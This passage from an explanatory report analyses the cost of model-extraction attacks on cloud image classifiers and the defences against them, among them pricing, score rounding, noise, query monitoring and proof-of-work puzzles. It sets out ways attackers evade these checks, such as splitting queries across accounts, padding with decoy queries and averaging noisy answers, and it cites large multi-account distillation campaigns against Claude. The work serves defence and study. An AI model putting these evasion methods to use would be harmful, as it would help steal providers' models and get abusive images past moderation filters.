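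An attacker who needs only part of a model, such as a moderation model's ability to detect weapons, can spend less on queries. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an experiment by Okada and colleagues in which copies limited to some of the victim model's classes scored higher than full copies made with the same number of queries.

With artificial images, even small improvements are expensive. The copy made by Truong and colleagues reached 85 percent accuracy after about 10 million queries, 88.1 percent after 20 million and 89.9 percent after 30 million, so the last 10 million queries would cost $10,000 and add 1.8 points. About 29 percent of the queries went into improving the generator that makes the images, or $5,700 of the $20,000 that 20 million queries would cost. Guiding the generator more precisely made the attack more expensive, because testing ten random changes to each generated image instead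 of one meant that the copy needed 20 million queries to reach 85 percent.

However, price does not rule out every attack with artificial images. Truong and colleagues copied a model that reads house numbers with 2 million queries, or $2,000, about the cost of labelling 50,000 pictures by hand at 4 cents each. *CaBaGe* (2024) uses several generators and keeps the classes balanced. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it needed 2.43 million queries to match the final accuracy an earlier method reached with 10 million. Those queries would cost $2,430, about as much as labelling 60,000 pictures. When the victim model returned only labels, the attack needed about 6 million queries to match the earlier method. A price that deters these attacks today may therefore stop deterring them as the methods improve.

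### Why a provider cannot simply raise the price

A provider could try to raise its price until copying costs at least as much as labelling a training set by hand. But the increase would cost honest customers far more than a thrifty attacker, because they send far more queries. Suppose a photo-sharing platform now pays $1,000 a month to check a million images. The table shows the price per image at which an attack would cost $2,400, and what the platform would pay at that price.

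| Queries the attacker needs | Price that makes the attack cost $2,400 | Platform's monthly bill at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | $1.60 | $1,600,000 |
| 12,000 | $0.20 | $200,000 |
| 100,000 | $0.024 | $24,000 |
| 20 million | $0.00012 | $120 |

To deter the 1,500-query attacker, the provider would have to charge the platform 1,600 times as much as it does now. The current price is already more than eight times what is needed to deter the attacker with artificial images. Even the smaller increases would probably drive customers away, because some honest services are very cheap. Oracle's *AI Vision Pricing*, for example, lists a price of $250 for classifying a million images, a quarter of what Amazon charges for image labels.

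Raising the price can also give more customers a reason to copy. Suppose a customer expects to check N images, and that training and running a copy costs K in total. Copying saves money if:

q·p + K < N·p, so N > q + K/p

If copying takes 1,500 queries (q) and $30 in other costs (K), it saves money for anyone with more than 31,500 images to check at a tenth of a cent each. If the provider raises the price to one cent, the threshold falls to 4,500 images, because the attacker's query bill and the bill that the copy avoids both rise tenfold while K stays the same.

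A monthly minimum charge would work better than a higher price per query. If customers had to pay at least $500 a month and could spend it on queries, the platform would still pay $1,000, while the attacker who makes 1,500 queries would pay $500 instead of $1.50. But the charge would drive away small businesses and developers who only want to test the service. AWS advertises Rekognition as having no minimum fee.

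The price per query, however high, does not deter a customer who already has the answers, because keeping them and training on them adds nothing to the query bill. The platform receives about 1,400 answers an hour in normal business. If 1 percent of its pictures are offensive, it will collect 750 offensive examples and tens of thousands of harmless ones in just over two days. These are also the best pictures for training, because a copy would have to check pictures of the same kind. The main obstacles are the provider's terms of service and the risk of getting caught.

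Some researchers have proposed setting prices, or the computing work required of customers, by how much a customer has learned about the model instead of how many queries they send. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, estimated how much of a decision tree each user could reconstruct from the answers received so far, and suggested that owners could base prices on this estimate. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed making users' computers solve a puzzle before users can read an answer, with harder puzzles for queries that reveal more about the model. Attackers would need up to 100 times as much computing effort, and ordinary users up to twice as much. The difference would be smaller for an attacker whose queries look like ordinary traffic.

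### Discounts, free images and extra accounts

Volume discounts mainly help large customers and attackers who need millions of queries. Amazon charges $0.001 for each of the first million images in a month, $0.0008 for the next 4 million, $0.0006 for the next 30 million and $0.00025 after that. An attacker who sent 20 million images in one month would therefore pay:

$1,000 + $3,200 + $9,000 = $13,200

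This is a third less than $20,000 but still far more than $2,400. Even Amazon's lowest rate is about twice the break-even price of $0.00012. At Oracle's rate, 20 million images would cost $5,000.

Free allowances matter more to small attackers. With Amazon's 1,000 free images a month, an attacker could send 12,000 queries without paying, in a year with one account or in a month with 12. The 100,000-query attack would take 100 accounts for a month or nine for a year, and the 20-million-query attack would take 20,000 accounts for a month.

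Opening accounts also takes time and money, since the attacker may need a separate email address, phone number or payment card for each. Few people would go to much trouble for the free images, which are worth only $1 per account per month, or $12 over a year. The sign-up credits of up to $200 are a stronger incentive. If every new account received the full amount, 100 accounts would have enough credit for 20 million images at the starting price. AWS could block the accounts, but until it did, the price per query would not limit the attack.

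Attackers have used many accounts at once to copy language models. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic of coordinated campaigns to reproduce the capabilities of its model Claude, using about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million queries. That is an average of roughly 670 queries per account, which would fit within Amazon's free monthly allowance. But a leading language model is worth far more than a classifier of animals and vehicles, so running thousands of accounts to copy one is easier to justify.

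Spreading queries over many accounts also undermines minimum charges and prices that rise with use, unless the provider can tell which accounts belong together. Kesarwani and colleagues proposed measuring how much a group of users could learn by pooling their answers. Checking every group of ten among 1,000 users would take more than 10²³ tests. They instead build a group by repeatedly adding the user whose answers reveal the most new information, which takes fewer than 10,000 tests. They designed the method for decision trees, where measuring what a user has learned is much easier than for an image network. Wang and colleagues note that heavy honest use and copying through many accounts can involve similar numbers and kinds of queries.

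Providers also limit how fast customers can send queries, but this does little to stop small attacks. At five images a second, 1,500 queries take five minutes, 100,000 take about five and a half hours, and 20 million take 46 days. According to AWS, customers can ask for limits higher than Rekognition's defaults.

### When the owner pays by the hour

The price per query may not affect the attacker at all if the victim is a custom model. Amazon charges the owner of a Custom Labels model $4 for each hour it runs on one inference unit, a fixed amount of computing power, with no separate charge per picture.

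The cost per image depends on how heavily the model is used. In an example from AWS's *Calculate inference units for Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels*, one inference unit handles five images a second, or 54,000 in three hours. That costs $12, or 22 cents per 1,000 images. An example on AWS's price page assumes 10,000 images an hour, or 40 cents per 1,000. Both rates are lower than the ready-made service's, but only if the owner keeps the model running at full capacity.

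Suppose the garden centres' flower recogniser runs day and night on one unit for a free phone app. The chain pays $96 a day, or $2,880 for 30 days. An attacker sends 2,550 flower pictures through the app, as many as Yu and colleagues used to copy a flower model. At five pictures a second, this takes eight and a half minutes. That much running time costs 57 cents, but the chain has already paid for the hour. If the model has spare capacity, the attacker pays no query fees and the chain's bill does not rise.

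The chain might pay extra if the attack came at a busy time. AWS's *Running a trained Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels model* explains that owners can set a maximum number of units, and the service then adds more when demand rises. A second unit would cost another $4 an hour. If the chain has not allowed for extra units, the service rejects requests above the model's capacity, so some of the app's real users might get an error. An attacker could avoid both the extra charge and the errors by sending one picture a minute, and would still finish in less than two days.

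For an attack with artificial images, capacity is a greater obstacle than price. Twenty million queries would occupy the whole unit for 46 days and use $4,444 worth of running time. The attacker would not pay for this, but the chain would almost certainly notice that its app had stopped working. The owner's limits on each user of the app can therefore matter much more than the provider's prices.

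Not all custom models work this way. Amazon also lets customers adapt its moderation model to their own pictures, and charges the owner $0.0012 per image for the first million images each month. If strangers could send pictures to such a model through the owner's website, a 1,500-query attack would add $1.80 to the owner's bill. On BigML's old marketplace, the attacker paid for the queries instead. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Google had a similar arrangement in 2016, with a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and an owner with a valuable model could charge more.

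A competitor could also build a similar flower recogniser without copying. The flower model that Yu and colleagues copied was trained on 6,146 pictures. Labelling that many at 4 cents each would cost about $246, and ten hours of training on Custom Labels would add $10. Copying the chain's model would save most of the $246, or more if only a botanist could label the flowers.

### What an honest model costs in 2026

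A stolen copy is worth less when there is a cheap, legitimate alternative. The table compares the cost of several ways to label the 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10. The prices for human labelling are the ones Shafran and colleagues found in 2024.

| Source of the labels | Cost per 1,000 pictures | Cost for 60,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | $33 to $40 | $2,000 to $2,400 |
| General vision-language model | about $2.10, estimated below | about $126 |
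| Amazon Rekognition | $1.00 | $60 |
| Oracle's image classifier | $0.25 | $15 |
| Free open-weight classifier | Computing only | Computing only |

The price of human labels varies. Under AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI*, which sends pictures to human reviewers, customers pay for each picture reviewed, and outside labelling companies set their own rates. Labellers also need training for some tasks, such as grading an eye disease, but not for simple ones like sorting cats from trucks.

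Vision-language models, which take pictures and written instructions, have made labelling much cheaper. The user can describe the categories in words instead of supplying examples. Providers usually charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data. *SNAPRAG* (2026), a paper on extracting stored documents from language-model systems, includes cost estimates at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a picture and its instructions take 1,000 input tokens and the answer takes 10 output tokens, then one label costs:

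1,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 10 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.0021

The real cost could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model and the size of the image. At this rate, the photo-sharing platform would pay $2,100 a month to check a million images, about twice as much as with Rekognition. The platform would spend less if it had the model label a training set once and then trained a small classifier on those labels. Some providers' terms may forbid this, so the platform would need a model whose terms or licence allow it.

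If such labels are good enough, they greatly reduce what an attacker can save by copying. The honest labelling bill for CIFAR-10 falls from $2,400 to $126, so the attacker who sends 20 million queries saves money only if each costs less than $0.0000063. At Amazon's prices, copying is cheaper than honest labelling only if the attacker sends at most about two queries per training picture, down from 40. Many attacks with real pictures still meet that condition, but they save very little. Paying Amazon to label 50,000 pictures costs $50, compared with $105 for the vision-language model.

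Free open-weight classifiers, which anyone can download, reduce the savings from copying further. For a platform that could use one of the free nudity detectors described earlier, even the $1.80 spent on copying Clarifai's model may be a waste of money. The platform would have to pay for computing to run either the free model or a stolen copy.

Copying remains worthwhile where labels need rare expertise. If a specialist charged $2 per scan, labelling the 1,255 ultrasound images used to train the gallbladder cancer model would cost $2,510. The 5,000 queries that Raj and colleagues used to copy it would cost $5 at a tenth of a cent each, though the copy was much less accurate than the original. With labels at $2, copying would cost less than labelling if it took fewer than 2,000 queries per training image, which would make even some attacks with artificial images worthwhile. A provider of such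 a model could charge more per query, because hospitals check far fewer scans than a social network checks photographs.

Someone who wants to get pictures past a particular company's filter still needs a copy of that filter, however cheap legitimate models are. The most this attacker would pay for a copy depends on how much they gain by getting the pictures through. A scammer who expects to earn $1,000 from pictures that a dating site would normally block can easily afford $12 for 12,000 queries, even if the copy is only moderately reliable.

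## What can a provider do to make copying more expensive?

A provider can make its answers less detailed, add noise to them, watch for suspicious queries, or make users do extra computing. Each of these measures burdens honest customers, as does raising prices, which affects them most. It is unclear which of these measures commercial vision services use. Liang and colleagues found no clear sign of added protection by 2022, and most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained themselves.

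### Less detailed answers

The simplest change is to return coarser scores. Google's emotion detector rates each emotion with one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Liang and colleagues imitated this by dividing the exact scores from Amazon and Face++ into ranges and replacing each score with the midpoint of its range, so anything from 0.5 up to 0.7 became 0.6. They then trained copies on the coarser scores. The table gives the change in fidelity, in percentage points.

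| Service | KDEF | RAF-DB | ExpW | FER+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −1.54 | −2.76 | −1.98 | −0.45 | −1.68 |
| Face++ | +0.43 | −0.76 | +0.31 | −0.98 | −0.25 |

Even the loss on Amazon is small. When the same team copied Microsoft's detector, each later doubling of queries added about 2 points, so an attacker with enough pictures could probably make up for coarser scores by sending twice as many.

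Rounding does more to stop an attacker who solves equations for the weights, which is possible when a custom model is a logistic regression on top of a known public network. If the service rounds to two decimal places, a score of 0.99 could come from any total (w·F(x) + β) between 4.18 and 5.29, so 513 answers no longer give the exact weights. The attacker could still fit an approximate copy, especially with pictures the model is unsure about, because a score of 0.50 fixes the total to within about 0.02. Rounding hardly affects honest customers, because Amazon's score for the gun picture has 14 decimal places, far more than anyone needs to set a threshold.

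A provider could go further and return only the label, though this may hinder attacks with adversarial examples more than it hinders copying. In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues copied small classifiers of digits and traffic signs with and without scores. Scores raised the agreement between copy and victim by at most 3 points. But with 50 pictures per class, adversarial examples made on the copy of the digit classifier fooled the victim 65 percent of the time if the attacker had seen scores and 48 percent if not.

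Withholding the scores also hurts attackers who have only unrelated photographs, as Atli and colleagues found with bird species. Attackers with relevant pictures can manage with labels alone, so they can also ignore any distortion of the scores that leaves the top label unchanged. *D-ADD* concludes that such distortion gives almost no protection against copying from labels. Withholding the scores would also hurt honest customers who rely on them.

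### Noise in the scores

A stronger kind of distortion sometimes changes the label as well. Wang and colleagues designed one, called Caliber, for accounts that a provider already suspects. Other customers get normal answers. Caliber adds random noise to the logits, the raw numbers behind a network's probabilities:

z′_c = z_c + ε_c

Here z_c is the logit for class c, and ε_c is noise drawn separately for each class from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

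The same σ can ruin one model's answers and barely affect another's, because networks differ in the scale of their logits. Caliber therefore compares σ with S, the median gap between the two highest logits on a set of test pictures. The intensity of the noise is:

v = σ² / S²

The provider chooses how much accuracy a suspected account should keep, then uses a curve fitted to the model to find the σ that produces it. In tests on 25 combinations of vision models and data sets, the actual accuracy differed from the target by an average of 1.1 percent.

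The obvious countermeasure is to send the same picture several times and average the answers, since the noise averages out to zero. If each answer has fresh noise, averaging M answers reduces the intensity from v to v/M. Wang and colleagues proved that no other way of combining the answers does better in the worst case. To reduce the intensity to a usable level, v_use, the attacker therefore needs:

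M ≥ v / v_use

Suppose the garden centres' flower recogniser has a median gap of 3, and σ is also 3, so v = 1. On a typical picture, the logit for daisy is 3 higher than the logit for sunflower. If those were the only two classes, the score for daisy without noise would be 95 percent, but with noise about one answer in four would be sunflower. An attacker who wants an intensity of 0.1 must send the picture at least 1/0.1 = 10 times. The average of ten answers gives the wrong flower about 1.3 percent of the time. For 2,550 flower pictures at a tenth of a cent per query, the bill rises from $2.55 to $25.50.

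A tenfold increase is therefore no obstacle to someone with good pictures, though it would turn a $20,000 attack with artificial images into a $200,000 one. The provider can also calculate the noise from the picture, so the same picture always gets the same noise. Sending the same picture again then doesn't help the attacker, who has to find or make near-duplicates instead.

Wang and colleagues say their bound applies to one picture, not to extraction as a whole. An attacker doesn't need the clean logits for any particular picture. Training a copy on thousands of different pictures also averages out some of the noise, and nobody has proved a minimum number of queries for that. The effect appears in their experiments, where they trained a victim model on 25,000 pictures from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and copied it with another 25,000, using three substitute designs.

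| Share of its accuracy the victim keeps | Victim's accuracy | Copies' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no noise) | 64.0% | 59.7% to 61.0% |
| 95% | 60.7% | 57.8% to 60.2% |
| 85% | 54.3% | 54.2% to 56.3% |
| 75% | 47.2% | 49.3% to 51.5% |

At the strongest setting, all three copies were more accurate than the noisy answers they learned from. The victim's accuracy fell by 16.8 points and the copies' by between 8.6 and 10.8, so an honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspected would lose more accuracy than a thief would. At the mildest setting, one copy lost no accuracy.

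Averaging worked about as well as the theory predicts. In a separate run at the 75 percent setting, a copy trained on one answer per picture was 50.0 percent accurate. Averaging four answers per picture raised accuracy to 56.9 percent, and averaging 16 raised it to 60.4 percent, almost the same as the 60.5 percent without noise. At Amazon's starting price, getting 16 answers instead of one would raise the bill from $25 to $400. When the noise depended only on the picture, the copy was still only 50.3 percent accurate with 16 repeats.

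Noise might work particularly well against attacks like CloudLeak that look for pictures near the boundary between two classes, because a small change in the logits can flip their labels. At the 75 percent setting, the noise flipped 73 percent of labels among the fifth of pictures with the smallest gaps, compared with 43 percent overall. Wang and colleagues expect these flipped labels to make such attacks less effective, but they tested only ordinary pictures.

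For a moderation endpoint, mistaking an honest customer for an attacker could have serious consequences. A filter that is normally right 92 percent of the time would be right only 69 percent at the method's strongest setting, and a site relying on it would publish more violent pictures without knowing why. The method's value therefore depends on how well the provider can tell attackers from honest customers. Wang and colleagues advise providers to keep it out of safety-critical uses and to let customers appeal.

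### Watching the queries

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues proposed, measures the distance between each new picture and the closest earlier picture from the same client that received the same label. An honest client's distances should roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers who alter pictures by a fixed recipe produce a different pattern.

The method of Papernot and colleagues, for example, changes each of a digit picture's 784 pixels by 0.1, so each new picture is about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 units from the old one. Hundreds of distances of almost exactly 2.8 make a spike that a bell curve would not have. Once a client has produced more than 100 distances, PRADA calculates their Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes. PRADA raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

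On the digit model, PRADA detected this attack after about 120 queries, soon after the altered pictures began, with no false alarms. Detection was harder on the traffic-sign model, where PRADA missed one of the four attacks when the threshold was low enough to avoid all false alarms. A higher threshold caught all four but raised many false alarms on honest queries from a car that photographs each sign 30 times as it approaches. Those pictures are close to one another and far from pictures of the next sign, so the distances between them do not follow a bell curve either. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

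An attacker can also hide the pattern by adding useless queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one. Adding ten for each of the 2,150 queries in the CloudLeak traffic-sign attack would raise its cost from $2.15 to about $24.

Yu and colleagues found that PRADA could miss their queries. Stricter thresholds caught more of them, but with false-positive rates of up to 93 percent. An attacker who sends only natural photographs is even harder to detect, because the queries have no artificial spacing. *Knockoff Nets* works this way, and *D-ADD* reports that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting it.

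Yu and colleagues proposed a detector that checks each picture separately. They trained a network called DefenseNet, then trained a second classifier on the features from each of its hidden layers to distinguish ordinary pictures from altered ones. The detector caught up to 91 percent of altered pictures, but they do not give its false-alarm rate, which matters at least as much.

If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary pictures, a photo-sharing platform that checks a million pictures a month would set off 10,000 false alarms. An attacker who sends 1,500 altered pictures would set off 1,365, so only about one alarm in eight would come from the attacker. The provider could do better by comparing the share of pictures flagged in each account, which would be 91 percent for the attacker and 1 percent for the platform. But an attacker who mixed the altered pictures into a large amount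 of ordinary traffic would be much harder to identify, and this detector could not identify one who sent only unaltered pictures.

Volume is no better as a warning sign, because the platform legitimately sends hundreds of times as many pictures as the attacker. Some honest customers also behave much like attackers. A company choosing between moderation services might send each one thousands of varied, carefully balanced test pictures within an hour and then never return. Blocking that account would lose the provider a potential customer.

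### Many accounts

Per-account limits fail if the attacker can open enough accounts. The campaigns to copy the language model Claude involved about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying queries with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

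If an attacker divided the 1,500 queries needed to copy Clarifai's detector among five accounts, each would send only 300 pictures, about as many as a developer might send while trying out the service. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can get around PRADA, their method for detecting copying attempts.

Providers can try to link accounts that belong to the same attacker. Anthropic traced copying campaigns against its models partly through IP addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. If an attacker hides those links, the provider can only compare the queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested this approach on chat messages. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost none of the simulated campaigns, while a monitor that looked for groups of accounts sending related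 queries caught most of the simple ones.

Like PRADA, that monitor had trouble telling honest customers from attackers. People who benchmark a model from several accounts look just like people copying it, and ordinary users also ask about the same things at the same time. Khilar found no detector that worked when the attacker controlled only a small share of the accounts, which is the normal situation for a large service. Pictures might be easier or harder to compare than chat messages, but an attack of 1,500 queries would leave much less evidence than one of 16 million.

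### Charging in computing time

The computing puzzles that Dziedzic and colleagues proposed get harder for users who seem to be learning an unusual amount about the model, so the provider does not have to decide who is an attacker.

The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The server sends a piece of text, and the user's computer tries different endings until the hash starts with k zeros. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. With k = 20 it takes about a million attempts, and with k = 23 about eight million. The server computes only one hash to check the result.

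To set the difficulty, the provider divides its training data among many extra models, 50 of them for CIFAR-10, and has them vote on each picture. If 48 of the 50 vote for "truck", the answer reveals little, because almost any part of the training data would have led to it. If the votes split 18, 17 and 15, the answer reveals more. The provider adds up this leakage for each user and subtracts what an honest user would have accumulated after the same number of queries. If the difference is x, the work grows in proportion to:

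aˣ, with a = 1.0075 in the experiments

At that value of a, every 93 units of excess leakage double the work. The table shows the effect on a CIFAR-10 model.

| User's pictures | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Increase | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data, honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 1.2 times | 65.7% |
| Same kind as the training data, attacker | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 1.2 times | 91.7% |
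| Unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 174 times | 87.8% |
| Artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 9 times | 87.2% |

The attacker who made the best copy had relevant pictures and did no more work than an honest user, although the paper's headline figure is 100 times as much work for attackers. That attacker also trained on another 8,000 pictures without sending them to the victim. Dziedzic and colleagues recognise that such pictures are valuable but point out that an attacker may not be able to collect them.

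Even the largest increase in the table amounts to running one computer for a day. At $1 an hour, that would cost $24, compared with $30 for the 30,000 queries at Amazon's starting price. The 34 days for artificial images would cost about $820, a small addition to the $20,000 for the queries. The puzzles would be a stronger deterrent on a free service, where the copier would have nothing else to pay for.

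Honest users in this test spent only about four thousandths of a second more per picture, but the test assumed that they send the same kind of pictures as the training data. A museum that checks paintings of nudes with a moderation model would probably split the vote much more often than a site full of holiday photos, so its computers would get harder puzzles even though it wasn't copying the model. The provider also has to train and run the extra models.

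Splitting the queries among many accounts could keep each account's total low. For that case, Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty from each query alone, so that extra accounts would not lower it, but they left this for future work.

### After the copy exists

A watermark helps a provider prove that someone has copied its model. The provider hides a pattern in the model's behaviour, for example by giving wrong labels to a few of the pictures that customers send. An attacker's model trained on these answers may repeat the mistakes, which an independently trained model would be unlikely to make.

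A small attack collects few of the deliberately wrong answers that a provider can use to mark copies. If one answer in 200 is wrong, a copy made with 1,500 queries contains only seven or eight marked pictures, while an honest platform that checks a million pictures a month gets 5,000 wrong answers. The provider could plant the pattern during training instead, but a small set of queries might not transfer it to the copy.

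As Dziedzic and colleagues point out, the provider also needs some access to the suspected copy. A watermark may help against someone who sells a copied filter, but it is useless against a scammer who keeps the copy private and uses it to find pictures that the original will let through.

Contract terms have a similar weakness. Terms such as Clarifai's ban on building competing products give a provider grounds to close an account or sue, but the provider first has to discover the copying and find out who did it. Anthropic's terms did not prevent the campaigns against Claude. Contract terms are most useful against established companies, which are easier to find and have something to lose.

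### What the owner of a custom model can do

The owner of a custom model can use many of these defences in its own app, without help from the cloud platform.

| Defence | Owner of a custom model | Cloud platform |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser scores or labels only | Yes, in its app | Yes, for anyone who calls the service directly |
| Noise in the scores | Yes, if the service returns a score for every class | Yes |
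| Watching each user's queries | Yes, for its app's users | Only by cloud account, unless the app identifies its users |
| Linking accounts | Among its app's users | Among cloud customers |
| Computing puzzles | Possible, but it must train extra models | Yes |
| Watermarks | Yes, through its training pictures or its app's answers | Yes |
| Contract terms | For its app's users | For cloud customers |
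| Changing the shared base network | Usually not | Yes |

Besides hiding scores and limiting how many pictures each user can send, the garden centre chain can run PRADA on each user's pictures. PRADA needs only the pictures and their labels, so the chain does not need to see inside the model. In the traffic-sign tests, PRADA used about 30 megabytes of memory for a user who had sent 6,000 pictures.

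The chain could also add noise like Caliber's, even if the service returns probabilities instead of logits. The difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the app can calculate these differences, add noise to the logarithms and convert the results back into probabilities. This would be of little use in an app that shows only names, unless the chain was willing to show some users the wrong flower name.

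These measures protect only the app. Someone with a stolen key to the cloud endpoint gets whatever answers the platform returns, so any protection there has to come from the platform. The platform can also recognise an attacker who targets several customers' models, a pattern no single owner can see.

Some defences need both the cloud platform and the model owner to take part. Kesarwani and colleagues designed a monitor that the platform would run for model owners. The owner supplies test examples and chooses a warning threshold. For each user, the platform trains a decision tree on the answers that user has received. It then measures how well this tree sorts the owner's examples into classes, as a percentage of how well the owner's own tree does. If the threshold is 75 percent and the user's tree reaches 80, the owner gets a warning and can decide whether to block that user.

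For an image model, the platform would have to keep training a neural network for every user, which takes much longer than training a decision tree. If all the queries came through the garden centres' app, the chain would also have to tell the platform which user sent each one.

Customers of a fixed API have far fewer options. A dating site that uses a ready-made moderation model cannot see the queries an attacker sends through another account, or change the answers the attacker gets. It has to rely on its own threshold and human reviewers.
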